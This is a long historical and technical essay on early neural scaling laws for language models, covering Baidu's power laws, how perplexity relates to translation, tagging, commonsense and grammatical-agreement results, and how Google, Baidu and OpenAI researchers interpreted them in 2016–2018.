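Hestness and colleagues suspected that the exponents came from the structure of each task, and called for theoretical work to explain them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues offered an explanation for language by calculating exponents from measurements of the text, without fitting them to the learning curves.

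Their theory starts from how far back a model can usefully look. To learn that a word affects another one n positions later, a model needs enough text to distinguish the connection from chance. Random variation in the counts shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where m is the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words). The strongest connections between tokens weaken with distance, as $n^{-\beta}$. Setting the two equal gives the longest useful distance:

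$$n^{*}\propto m^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Longer context also makes the next token easier to predict. If the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$, then a model that uses all the context up to $n^{*}$ has a loss of

$$L-L_{\infty}\propto (n^{*})^{-\gamma}\propto m^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

where $L_{\infty}$ is the floor. More data lowers the loss mainly by letting the model use words from further back.

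Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β in two collections of text. For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of −0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, which gives −0.141. The learning curves of Transformers trained on these texts agreed with both predictions, within fairly wide margins of error. But the team needed well-trained language models to estimate γ, so the theory cannot yet predict a learning curve from raw text alone.

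Both exponents are more than twice Baidu's −0.066 for words, and the paper did not test the theory on Baidu's data. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its useful distance, an assumption that Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for n-gram models and shallow networks. Their experiments reached useful distances of only a few tens of tokens.

That is already about as long as one of the shuffled sentences in the One Billion Word Benchmark. If the theory is right, a model trained on enough of this text would run out of useful context at the start of the sentence, and its learning curve would begin to flatten. This could be one reason Baidu's exponent was so small.

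## Whether lower perplexity brought better performance on other tasks

Baidu's learning curves made the loss of language models roughly predictable, but people rarely want a model just for its low loss. The lower loss of larger models means they are better only if models that predict text better are also more useful for other tasks, or more competent at language.

Lower perplexity could plausibly bring better performance on other tasks, because predicting words well often requires grammar and knowledge of the world. To predict the form of a verb reliably, for example, a model must keep track of the subject. But perplexity is an average over all words, and most words require little of either. A model could therefore improve a lot on easy words while hardly improving on difficult ones.

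Researchers had three ways to test whether lower perplexity brought better performance on other tasks. They could enlarge a system trained for a task such as translation, although this would show only that capacity helps with that task. They could reuse a trained language model on another task to see whether anything it had learned from predicting words transferred. They could also test the model's grammar directly.

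### Translation with 8.7 billion parameters

A neural translation system is a language model with an extra input. It predicts each word of the translation from the source sentence and the words it has already produced, so it has a perplexity too. To score the finished translation, researchers usually use BLEU, which measures how closely it matches a human one:

$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot B\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

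Here $p_n$ is the share of n-word sequences in the machine's translation that also occur in the human translation, and B lowers the score if the machine's translation is too short. Suppose the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine produces "the cat sat on a mat". Five of its six words match, as do three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of 54. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set. BLEU is a crude measure, because a good translation can use different words from the human one.

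Shazeer and colleagues added mixture-of-experts layers, which run only a few of many small networks, called experts, for each word, to a version of Google's earlier translation system, GNMT. They reduced its LSTM layers from 17 to 5 and added two layers with up to 2,048 experts each. The new system had 8.7 billion parameters, compared with GNMT's 278 million, but did 40% as much arithmetic per word.

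| Test | System | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | GNMT | 2.79 | 39.22 |
| English to French | GNMT with reinforcement learning | 2.96 | 39.92 |
| English to French | Mixture of experts | 2.63 | 40.56 |
| English to German | GNMT | 5.25 | 24.91 |
| English to German | GNMT with reinforcement learning | 8.08 | 24.66 |
| English to German | Mixture of experts | 4.64 | 26.03 |
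| English to French, Google's own data | GNMT | 2.87 | 35.56 |
| English to French, Google's own data | Mixture of experts | 2.69 | 36.57 |

The mixture of experts had a lower perplexity and a higher BLEU score than GNMT on all three tests, but a larger drop in perplexity did not always come with a larger gain in BLEU. On the public French test, its loss was 0.06 nats lower than GNMT's and its BLEU score was 1.34 points higher. On the German test, its loss was 0.12 nats lower, twice the French difference, but its BLEU score was only 1.12 points higher.

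Reinforcement learning could also improve GNMT's BLEU score while making its perplexity worse. This extra training rewarded good complete translations instead of correct next words. In French, it raised both perplexity and BLEU. In German, it raised the loss by 0.43 nats, a very large increase for these experiments, but BLEU fell by only a quarter of a point. Lower perplexity seems to go with better translation mainly when the systems compared have been trained for the same objective.

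These scores also come only from the largest mixture-of-experts models, which differ from GNMT in depth as well as capacity. They show that a very large sparse model can translate better with less arithmetic, but not how translation quality changes with size.

Shazeer and colleagues also trained a single model on twelve language pairs, six into English and six out of it. Its perplexity was 3.35, 19% lower than the 4.14 of a multilingual GNMT, and its BLEU scores were higher for eleven of the twelve pairs. It also scored higher than GNMT models trained on a single language pair for eight pairs. But from English to Korean it scored 16.62, compared with 18.41 for the multilingual GNMT and 19.75 for the single-pair model. Shazeer and colleagues attributed the low score to severe overtraining, because the training data for the rarer language pairs repeated a small number of examples many times.

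The same model, however, made its largest gain, 5.84 points, when translating from Korean to English. The average gain was 4.0 points into English and 1.1 points out of it. One possible reason for the difference is that the model was trained to write English on data from six language pairs but to write Korean on only one, so it could more easily memorise the Korean sentences. Average perplexity improved greatly even though the model did clearly worse on one of the tasks.

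### Reusing Google's language model to find names

In 2016 Google released its best single language model, which had a perplexity of 30.0. Peters, Ammar and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models*, used it to help a sequence-tagging system recognise names. Such a system has to represent each word in its context, because a word like "Central" is part of an organisation's name in "A Central Bank spokesman" and part of a place name in "The Central African Republic".

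The team, at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, removed the language model's softmax layer and ran each sentence through the rest of the model. The top LSTM layer produced 1,024 numbers for each word, which the team gave to a recurrent tagging network as an additional input. They trained the tagger on labelled examples and left the language model unchanged. Because Google's model processes text only from left to right, they also trained a smaller one that processes it from right to left.

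The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it finds. On a standard test of finding names in news articles, adding the language models raised F1 from 90.87 to 91.93. On a second task, dividing sentences into short phrases, F1 rose from 95.00 to 96.37. Both of the higher scores were the best published at the time.

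Peters and colleagues also varied the language model, which makes their paper the most direct 2017 test of the premise. They trained each version of the tagger ten times.

| Left-to-right language model | Right-to-left language model | Perplexities | F1 on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | | 90.87 |
| 512 cells, trained only on the task's own text | The same | 106.9 and 104.2 | 90.79 |
| 2,048 cells | None | 47.7 | 91.40 |
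| 2,048 cells | 2,048 cells | 47.7 and 47.3 | 91.62 |
| Google's released model | None | 30.0 | 91.66 |
| Google's released model | 2,048 cells | 30.0 and 47.3 | 91.93 |

The perplexities in the second row come from a different text, so they are not comparable with the others. That row still shows that adding a language model did not help unless the model had learned from much more text than the tagger. Giving the tagger more parameters did not help either.

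Replacing the smaller left-to-right model with Google's raised F1 by 0.26 or 0.31 points, depending on whether the tagger also used a right-to-left model. With ten runs each, these differences are unlikely to be chance, but they are small. The language model's loss fell by 0.46 nats, more than half the gap between Google's smallest and best networks in 2016, while the tagger's shortfall from a perfect score shrank by only 3 to 4%. Adding any language model trained on a billion words helped the tagger more than switching to the best one.

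The two models also differed in more than size and perplexity. Google's had two LSTM layers instead of one, passed twice as many numbers to the tagger, trained for much longer, and built its word vectors from spelling, which could be especially useful for unfamiliar names. The comparison supports the claim that better language models are more useful, but two models are too few to separate the effect of lower perplexity from the effects of these other differences.

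The language models helped more when labelled examples were scarce. With only 1% of the labelled examples, they raised F1 by 3.35 points, from 67.66 to 71.01. They also raised F1 for recognizing technical terms in scientific papers from 49.93 to 54.05, although they had been trained on news. But when Peters and colleagues removed the tagger's own recurrent layers and relied on the language models alone, F1 fell to 88.17, which was worse than with no language model. Learning to predict words had therefore produced only some of the information needed to recognize names.

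### Commonsense questions

A year later, Trinh and Le (2018) at Google Brain tested large recurrent language models on questions without any training on the task. Their paper, *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar alone cannot determine what "it" refers to.

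Their method substitutes each candidate for the pronoun and compares the probabilities that the language model assigns. Comparing whole sentences works poorly because the model may reject "the trophy" merely for being a rare phrase. Trinh and Le therefore compared only the probability of the words after the substitution:

$$P(\text{is too big}\mid\dots\text{because the trophy})\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{is too big}\mid\dots\text{because the suitcase})$$

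Most of Trinh and Le's networks had the same design as Google's largest from 2016. On a set of 273 Winograd schemas, where guessing gives 50% and the best earlier system had reached 52.8%, a single model answered 56.4% correctly and an ensemble of ten answered 61.5%. Trinh and Le then selected a million web documents that shared the most word sequences with the test questions, without using the answers. One model trained on these documents reached 62.6%, and adding four such models to the ensemble gave 63.7%.

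With 273 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the ensembles were clearly better than chance, but the first single model was only barely better. On an easier set of 60 questions, an ensemble of five reached 70.0%, compared with an earlier record of 66.7%, a difference of two questions.

Trinh and Le systematically varied the training text but not the size of the network. Of their five text collections, the One Billion Word Benchmark gave the worst results on commonsense questions, below books, web pages and even a small set of encyclopedia passages. This was partly because networks for the other collections could start from parameters already trained on the benchmark. Still, performance on these questions evidently depended on which text a model learned to predict, and perplexity on the benchmark's shuffled news sentences does not measure that effect.

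Researchers also dispute what the scores measured. Trinh and Le found that the word that determines the correct answer, such as "big", often contributed most to the model's choice, and they took this as a sign that the model had a good grasp of commonsense knowledge. *Back to Square One* (2021) argued that some schemas can be solved through simple word associations, and reported that all the language models it tested performed at chance once it controlled for such shortcuts.

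### Subject–verb agreement

The most serious evidence against the premise came from a test of grammar. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) examined whether networks choose the right verb form after beginnings such as "The keys to the cabinet". The verb must be "are" to agree with "keys", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. They used the term "attractor" for a noun like "cabinet" that comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. A language model passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

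Linzen and colleagues used about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences to study whether LSTMs learn subject-verb agreement. A language model with 50 units chose the wrong verb form in 6.8% of all test sentences, but in 32.6% of a sample with one attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. An LSTM of the same size trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural was wrong in only 0.8% of cases overall. Fifty units were therefore enough to learn most of the pattern, and the language model's errors seemed to come from its training objective.

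Linzen and colleagues tested Google's released model, which had more than 300 times as many units as theirs, to check whether their language model was too small. Because Google's model took about five seconds per sentence, they used 500 sentences for each number of attractors. With one attractor, its error rate was 28.5%, hardly better than the small model's. With four, it did worse than a rule that always chooses the singular. They concluded that language modelling alone was not enough to learn such dependencies.

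This could hardly have shown up in perplexity. In the version of the test set that Kuncoro and colleagues later described, only 5.3% of the sentences have attractors, and the verbs in question make up about 0.24% of all the words. If a model went from giving the two forms equal probability to always predicting the right one, its loss on each of these verbs would fall by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but its average loss over all words would fall by less than 0.002 nats. When Google doubled the number of memory cells from 1,024 to 2,048, the average loss fell by about 60 times as much.

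However, Google's model had trained on news, while the small model had trained on Wikipedia, the source of the test sentences, which weakens the comparison. Later experiments suggest that this and other details of training mattered a great deal. Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, trained a language model with two layers of 1,200 units that did much better than Google's. But they kept only the 100 most common words and replaced all others with their parts of speech, which they acknowledged was a form of supervision. They also varied the size of networks trained specifically on agreement. Accuracy improved as these grew from 50 to 150 and 450 units, but only slightly from 450 to 1,350.

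In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned the negative result with an ordinary language model. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and was trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia, a tenth as much text as Google's model. On the test sentences of Linzen and colleagues, it did much better than Google's model and nearly as well as the network trained specifically on agreement. They attributed this to careful tuning but did not establish which differences between the models were responsible.

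"Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically" also reported tests on grammatical nonsense, such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", where meaning doesn't help in choosing between singular and plural forms. In Italian, the networks chose the right form in 85.5% of nonsense sentences, compared with 88.4% for human volunteers. Across 68 LSTMs for each of four languages, those with lower perplexity tended to choose the right form more often, with correlations between perplexity and accuracy from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. This is the broadest evidence in any of these studies that lower perplexity accompanies better performance on other tasks, but it appeared only in March 2018, and the networks differed in tuning as well as size.

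A few months later, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) clarified the role of size in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. They trained LSTM language models of several widths on the Wikipedia sentences. Increasing the width from 50 to 150 units changed perplexity by only about 10% but made a large difference to agreement. Jia (2019) gives some of the error rates in a blog post of the same title, and the table combines them with those from the earlier papers.

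| Network | Errors with one attractor | Errors with four attractors |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 50 units (Linzen and colleagues) | 33% | about 70% |
| Google's released language model (Linzen and colleagues) | 28.5% | about 45% |
| Trained on agreement, 50 units (Linzen and colleagues) | 4.1% | 17.6% |
| Language model, 350 units (Kuncoro and colleagues) | 3.0% | about 14% |

Kuncoro and colleagues also tested a language model trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark. Its error rate with four attractors was 20%, less than half that of Google's model in the 2016 test, so the earlier test probably understated what a network could learn from the benchmark. But the model still did worse than their own 350-unit network, which was trained on far less text.

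They also found a flaw in the test. In about 80% of sentences with several attractors, the subject is the first noun, so a network can often succeed by remembering that noun, without using the sentence's structure. When they removed this regularity, they found that their LSTM had partly relied on it.

### When perplexity predicts grammar and when it doesn't

Gulordava and colleagues found that perplexity and agreement were correlated among LSTMs trained on the same text. Kuncoro and colleagues called the relationship loose, but they compared different kinds of model, testing recurrent neural network grammars as well as LSTMs. These grammars, which build up the phrases of a sentence explicitly, had a worse perplexity than the LSTM (77.9 compared with 72.6) but made fewer agreement errors with four attractors (about 9% compared with 14%).

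*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) later compared several architectures on 34 sets of grammatical tests and found that perplexity was a poor guide to their scores. In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021), perplexity and grammatical scores both improved with more training text, but models trained on the same text had similar perplexities and very different grammatical scores. Perplexity is therefore more useful for judging the effect of scaling up one kind of model than for comparing different kinds.

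Even within one kind of model, adding units or training text did not always improve accuracy on syntax. In the most systematic test of size in this line of work, *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019) trained 125 LSTMs, using five widths, five amounts of text and five samples of each amount. It tested them on specific constructions, using sentence pairs similar to those in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018). Accuracy improved with width up to 400 units per layer, but not at 800 or 1,600. More text helped between 2 and 10 million words and between 20 and 40 million, with no clear gain from 10 to 20 million or from 40 to 80 million.

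Van Schijndel and colleagues estimated that LSTMs would need more than 10 billion words to match people on each of the remaining constructions, and in most cases trillions to become nearly perfect. They extrapolated from a single doubling of the data. Their largest dataset was only a tenth of the One Billion Word Benchmark, perhaps too little for the widest networks to show an advantage. Networks of all widths also used the same dropout rate. The plateau is good evidence about small datasets but much weaker evidence about models that grow along with their data.

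### The evidence available in December 2017

When Baidu published its power laws, the evidence that lower perplexity improved performance on other tasks came mainly from translation and tagging, along with OpenAI's reuse of a model trained on product reviews. The favorable results on subject-verb agreement and the commonsense experiments came months later. The early evidence justified trying larger language models in other systems, but the best-known direct test of a very large model was evidence against the stronger claim that lower perplexity meant greater competence at grammar.

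Nobody could yet convert a forecast of loss into a forecast of performance on other tasks, either. A fall of 0.06 nats came with a gain of 1.3 BLEU points in French translation, while a fall of 0.46 nats came with a gain of about 0.3 F1 points in recognising names. The scales differ, and nobody had more than a few measurements of either relationship. Someone who trusted Baidu's curve completely could have estimated the loss of a model trained on twice as much text, but not how much better it would translate, find names or choose verbs.

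## Who drew which conclusion in 2016 and 2017

Nobody in 2017 could use a forecast of a model's loss to predict how useful the model would be, but researchers and companies still had to decide what the results meant for their plans. Their papers, newsletters and emails from the time show that they drew very different conclusions, some of which had little to do with language models.

### Four conclusions and what they assume

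The experiments could support at least four conclusions, each stronger than the last:

1. Larger models do better on the One Billion Word Benchmark. This assumes only that size, and not just better tuning, caused much of the improvement.
2. Models should grow along with their training data. This assumes that extra capacity helps more when there is more text, and that the pattern isn't peculiar to shuffled news sentences.
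3. Researchers can forecast the gains, so a company can buy data and compute for a known return. This assumes that the curve continues beyond the largest model measured, that engineers can keep tuning larger models well, and that a lower loss is worth paying for.
4. Scaling up language models is a route to general ability. This assumes that predicting text well enough requires general ability, that a model can get there with obtainable text and hardware, and that no essential ingredient is missing.

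The last conclusion is different from the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, will need huge amounts of compute. Someone can believe that AGI will need that much compute without believing that compute is enough or that language models will play any part.

### Google's plan for a trillion parameters

In February 2016, Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that larger models did better, which they called unsurprising in a results section headed "Size Matters". Their best models were the largest that fit into a GPU's memory, so they stopped increasing the size because of the hardware, not because the gains had run out.

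They also believed that a very good model of language "will require large models, and thus large amounts of data". They had not measured this, because all their networks trained on the same text. They argued by analogy with image recognition, where ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had allowed researchers to train much more complex networks.

They expected better language models to help "often (although not always)" with tasks such as translation and question answering, and they considered language modelling crucial for language understanding. They did not suggest that language models would develop general ability, and they did not forecast how much a still larger network would improve.

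Noam Shazeer worked on both Google papers. In January 2017 Shazeer and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean, the head of Google Brain, wrote that scale in data and model size had been "central to the success of deep learning". They cited the 2016 language models as one example among several from text, images and speech. They also made the measurement missing in 2016, finding that extra experts lowered the loss more after 100 billion words of training than after 10 billion. They called this unsurprising too. In December 2017, Baidu's team wrote that it was "widely believed" that larger models and more data should improve accuracy. None of the three teams claimed to have discovered that bigger networks do better.

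Shazeer and colleagues at Google also had the most ambitious goal, to train a model with a trillion parameters on a trillion words of text. They thought this should be possible just by adding hardware. If the number of GPUs grows in proportion to the number of experts, each GPU holds as many experts and processes as many words per step as before, so its memory use, its communication with other GPUs and the time per step stay the same. Their largest model had about a billion parameters per GPU, so a trillion parameters would have taken about 1,000 GPUs.

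They did not estimate how well a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion words would predict text. With the same design, it would have had about a million experts, each trained on about 4 million words. In their best model on the 100-billion-word dataset, each expert was trained on about 6 million words, compared with about 3 million in the larger model that did slightly worse. So even a trillion words might not have been enough text for a trillion parameters. They believed that capacity should grow with data and hoped that a larger model would absorb more of the knowledge in its training text, but the paper made no claim about general ability.

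### Baidu's advice on data and hardware

Hestness and colleagues wrote that the search for better network designs often depends on "unreliable epiphany", while data and compute may give researchers more control over progress. They presented their learning curves as a way to estimate the cost of beating the best existing results. In a blog post that the investment website ETF Trends republished, Baidu's researchers said they hoped the findings would start a broader conversation about how to speed up deep learning.

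Hestness and colleagues at Baidu advised testing new designs on small datasets. The designs they had compared improved at the same relative rate as data grew, so a design that leads on a small dataset should keep its lead on a large one. Jozefowicz and colleagues had written almost the opposite in 2016, that many ideas work on small datasets but fail to help on larger ones. Baidu's measurements were better, but for word prediction they covered only LSTMs of two depths and one other recurrent design. Hestness and colleagues also warned that a small dataset must still be large enough for the power law to hold, and they left open how to tell whether one is.

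Baidu's researchers told chip designers to expect a "predictable step function improvement" in accuracy from each faster generation of hardware. The size of the step depends heavily on the task. The calculations in the table use Baidu's exponents and assume that compute is proportional to the amount of data times the number of parameters.

| Task | Fall in error when compute doubles | Extra compute needed to offset a 20% higher error | Extra data needed to match a method that cuts error by 10% |
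|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 2.7% | 110 times | 5 times |
| Predicting characters | 3.6% | 32 times | 3.1 times |
| Translation | 5.1% | 11 times | 2.3 times |
| Speech recognition | 13% | 2.6 times | 1.4 times |

Low-precision arithmetic and sparse models speed up computation but can make a model less accurate, by up to 20% in Baidu's example. Hestness and colleagues suggested that such losses "might be easily recoverable", because faster computation would allow larger models and more data. If the 20% means a higher error, then by the numbers above a speech recogniser would need to run 2.6 times as fast to make up for it, which is plausible, but a word model would need to run about 110 times as fast.

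The forecasts were also more useful for speech recognition because its error measure, the share of wrong characters, is close to what a user notices. A language model's loss is much further removed from anything a customer would pay for. Baidu argued for investment on the grounds that better accuracy improves products, which brings in users and money. The case for buying data and compute for a known return was therefore strong for speech recognition but much weaker for language models.

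Hestness and colleagues did not extend the argument to general ability. They expected insufficient data, slow computation or irreducible error to limit progress, and wrote that going beyond irreducible error would take techniques "outside the straightforward recipe".

### The case for new methods

Small exponents also mean that improving a language model takes much more data and hardware, as Hestness and colleagues at Baidu recognized. In a passage headed "Beating the Power-law", they wrote that the potential gains would be "immense", especially in language modelling, if someone found a way to make the learning curve steeper. With an exponent of −0.5, the best case in some of the theory they reviewed, halving a word model's loss would take four times as much text, instead of about 39,000 times as much.

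They had found nothing that changed the exponent. To change it, a model would have to learn more from each additional example, which they thought might be difficult without changing the data. They suggested studying data filtering, learning from a few examples, replaying past experience, and generative adversarial networks, which can produce artificial examples.

Hestness and colleagues noted that better designs shifted the learning curve down but did not change its exponent. Such shifts can still be very valuable, because when a curve is this shallow, even a small reduction in loss would otherwise take much more data. A method that lowers a word model's loss by 10% at every data size gives the same improvement as using five times the text, or about 15 times the compute.

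Improvements of that size did happen. Google's LSTM with 2,048 cells had a loss about 10% lower than the simple recurrent network of the same width that Ji and colleagues trained in 2015. Baidu's curves therefore don't show whether a company should spend its next dollar on chips or on researchers, though they suggest that research on methods is worth more, relative to data and chips, in language modelling than in speech recognition.

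Two critics doubted that scale could fix the main weaknesses of deep learning. François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the Keras programming library, wrote in *The Limitations of Deep Learning* (2017) that more layers and more training data would help only superficially. For example, he argued that a network could not learn to write software from a product manager's description, even with a huge number of examples. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten concerns in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), starting with how much data the method needs. He thought AGI would require combining deep learning with other techniques.

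Chollet's example no longer holds, because language models now routinely write software from descriptions. But training methods changed as well, so this doesn't show that larger networks alone were enough. Both critics were largely concerned with how networks perform in situations unlike their training data. Baidu's curves couldn't show this, because the team tested its models on the same kind of data it had trained them on. The criticism therefore casts doubt on whether lower loss leads to general ability, but not on the forecasts of loss themselves.

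### Two newsletters by Jack Clark

Jack Clark of OpenAI wrote about two of the three papers in the newsletter *Import AI* soon after they appeared. On 30 January 2017, in *"Outrageously large" neural nets, AI for math*, Clark reported that Google had found a way to build networks 1,000 times larger than existing ones with only slight losses in efficiency.

Clark was most convinced by how little hardware the new method needed. Google's earlier translation system had trained for six days on 96 GPUs, and the mixture-of-experts model got better results after six days on 64. Clark joked that someone should send flowers and condolences to the head of Nvidia, which makes the GPUs. So one natural reading of the paper in early 2017 was that AI might need fewer chips. But Clark also highlighted the aim of training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, and looked forward to a follow-up paper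 that achieved it.

On 25 December 2017, in *Why Uber is betting on evolution*, Clark described Baidu's results as "the beginnings of a theory for deep learning". Clark wrote that once a model passed a certain accuracy threshold, researchers could expect to reach a given performance, within a rough margin of error, by adding computers, data or both. This claim was a little stronger than Baidu's results, since Baidu's power law required the data and the model to grow together and the team had not measured accuracy against compute. Clark called the insight useful but said it needed experimental validation.

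Clark's main conclusion was that compute "will become as strategic as data". The rest of the issue supported this, covering Facebook's data centres and Uber's work on evolutionary algorithms, which often used hundreds or thousands of processors at once. Clark saw a growing need for compute across AI, not only in language modelling, which was one of the four fields in Baidu's study.

### What OpenAI's leaders wrote at the time

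OpenAI was already planning to spend far more on compute, for reasons that had little to do with language models. The best evidence is a set of emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, one of its founders. OpenAI chose the emails to support its side and blacked out some passages, so a topic's absence is only weak evidence that it wasn't discussed. But the emails show when they were written, and the writers did not know how things would turn out.

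On 19 February 2016, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He said that large clusters of computers were worth having but played "a less important role", and that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now". Eight days earlier, Google's team had released a revised version of its language-modelling paper, which thanks Sutskever for help and discussions. He probably knew about the results, but still didn't regard scale as the main obstacle.

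The emphasis had changed by 12 June 2017, when Sutskever wrote in an update to Musk that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". This was partly because it had recently become possible to combine hundreds of GPUs in one experiment, so a large cluster could run experiments 100 times larger than a single machine could in a similar time. Sutskever's main example was a program that played the video game Dota 2. He also described self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other, as "a key path to AGI".

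A month later, Sutskever sent an email asking for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He wrote that there was reason to believe AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. He argued that AGI would be impossible if computers were too slow, just as no amount of cleverness would reveal how the universe works if the particle accelerator were too small. His recent examples of large-scale computing were Google's automated search for a better classifier and Facebook's training of an image network on 256 GPUs. He expected AI to handle language well soon, with convincing chatbots within three years, but did not present language as the route to AGI.

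Sutskever did not think hardware would be enough either. The July email lists several missing ideas, including how to use knowledge of one thing to learn another and how to adapt to unfamiliar situations. These overlap considerably with the weaknesses Chollet and Marcus described. Sutskever disagreed with them mainly about the remedy. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they could run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, while the critics thought the approach itself had to change.

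Greg Brockman, another founder, still described self-play as OpenAI's "credible path" on 31 January 2018, and wrote that Dota and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had validated it. He also listed ten major advances of the previous five years, including two in machine translation but no language model.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then at Tesla, came closer to the idea that scale might be enough than Sutskever did in his emails. In an email to Musk on the same day, Karpathy wrote that he strongly suspected compute would be "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" for AGI. He argued that systems, data and computing power had driven progress, while the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. His email was also about AI in general and did not mention language models.

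### The review-trained model and a safety argument

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time. They wanted to see whether the network would learn features useful for other tasks. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Using this and the network's other features, a simple classifier achieved the best published result on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews.

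"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (2017) is directly linked to Google's results, because its co-author Rafal Jozefowicz had led the 2016 work before moving to OpenAI. The researchers chose a large dataset partly because Google's team had found that results on small ones depended mostly on regularization. They wrote that features corresponding to high-level concepts, such as sentiment, appeared when the network had enough capacity, data and compute. This supports the idea that a larger language model can learn something useful beyond prediction. But they did not measure how the benefit changed with size, and recognising sentiment in reviews is a narrow ability.

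By the end of 2018, language had become more prominent in OpenAI's plans. In an email on 17 December, Sam Altman told Musk that OpenAI was "making fast progress on language" and hoped to use unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled examples, to build models that could do hard things. OpenAI had released GPT-1, a language model built on the Transformer, six months earlier, so the change can't be credited to the recurrent models alone.

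Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew a related conclusion in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), arguing that people might build AGI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. A large neural network might reproduce fast human thinking, and some form of reinforcement learning might train it to do the rest. He thought this was plausible enough for safety researchers to prepare for, but did not claim it was certain. His argument shows that someone could take AGI from existing methods seriously in 2016 without a power law. Because it did not depend on benchmark results for language models, it is not evidence of how people read Google's experiments.

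### Later recollections

Many accounts of this period come from people who already knew that large language models had succeeded. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has often described an early document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, but that the document "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular". The document also covered robotics and the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo and Dota.

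The date of Amodei's document is uncertain. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would place it in mid-2018. But he also said that Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019, appeared a couple of years later, which fits 2017 better. With either date, his recollection is consistent with the emails from the time, in which OpenAI's leaders valued compute for many kinds of AI, but it is not good evidence that he saw language models as the route to AGI in 2017.

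In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take "vast quantities of compute". In December 2024, it connected this realisation with its work on Dota. Sutskever's emails of June and July 2017 support both statements, apart from the exact month. They don't support the claim that Google's or Baidu's language models led OpenAI to that view, and Baidu's paper had not yet appeared when he wrote them.

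Later accounts also interpreted the review-trained model differently. At a chip conference in August 2024, Cai (2024) presented it near the start of *Predictable Scaling and Infrastructure*, a talk about how predictably models improve with scale. That makes sense as a history of OpenAI's language models, but the 2017 paper was about what one large network had learned, and it contained no curve for predicting how well the next one would perform.

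### Who was first?

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that in 2019 and 2020 he and a group at OpenAI had been "among the first to recognize" what people now call scaling laws or the scaling hypothesis. A scaling law is a measured relation between error and the amount of data, parameters or compute. The scaling hypothesis is the much broader claim that making models larger will keep producing new abilities.

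Baidu clearly had scaling laws before OpenAI did. Hestness and colleagues published power laws for language models in December 2017, along with curves for the best model size. OpenAI's 2020 work extended such measurements to other quantities, including compute. Amodei's cautious phrase "among the first" is defensible for that broader set of results, but not for the discovery that a language model's loss follows a power law in the amount of data.

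Hestness and colleagues at Baidu believed they were the first to measure both learning curves and model sizes across such a broad range of tasks and models. They credited Banko and Brill's 2001 experiments on confusable words with an earlier learning curve that appeared to follow a power law. From the same experiments, they estimated that the size of two kinds of model had grown as the amount of data to the power 0.72. This is close to the 0.69 that Baidu found for two-layer LSTMs, so the rule for model growth also had a rough precedent.

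Amodei had also helped make an earlier measurement at Baidu. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper on speech recognition, reported how the error of a network with 68 million parameters fell as the training data grew. Hestness and colleagues described that improvement as a power law. The paper lists Amodei first among its many authors, who also include Andrew Ng, Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos. Narang and Diamos also co-wrote the 2017 study. The histories of Baidu's and OpenAI's scaling research therefore overlap more than a dispute over who came first suggests.

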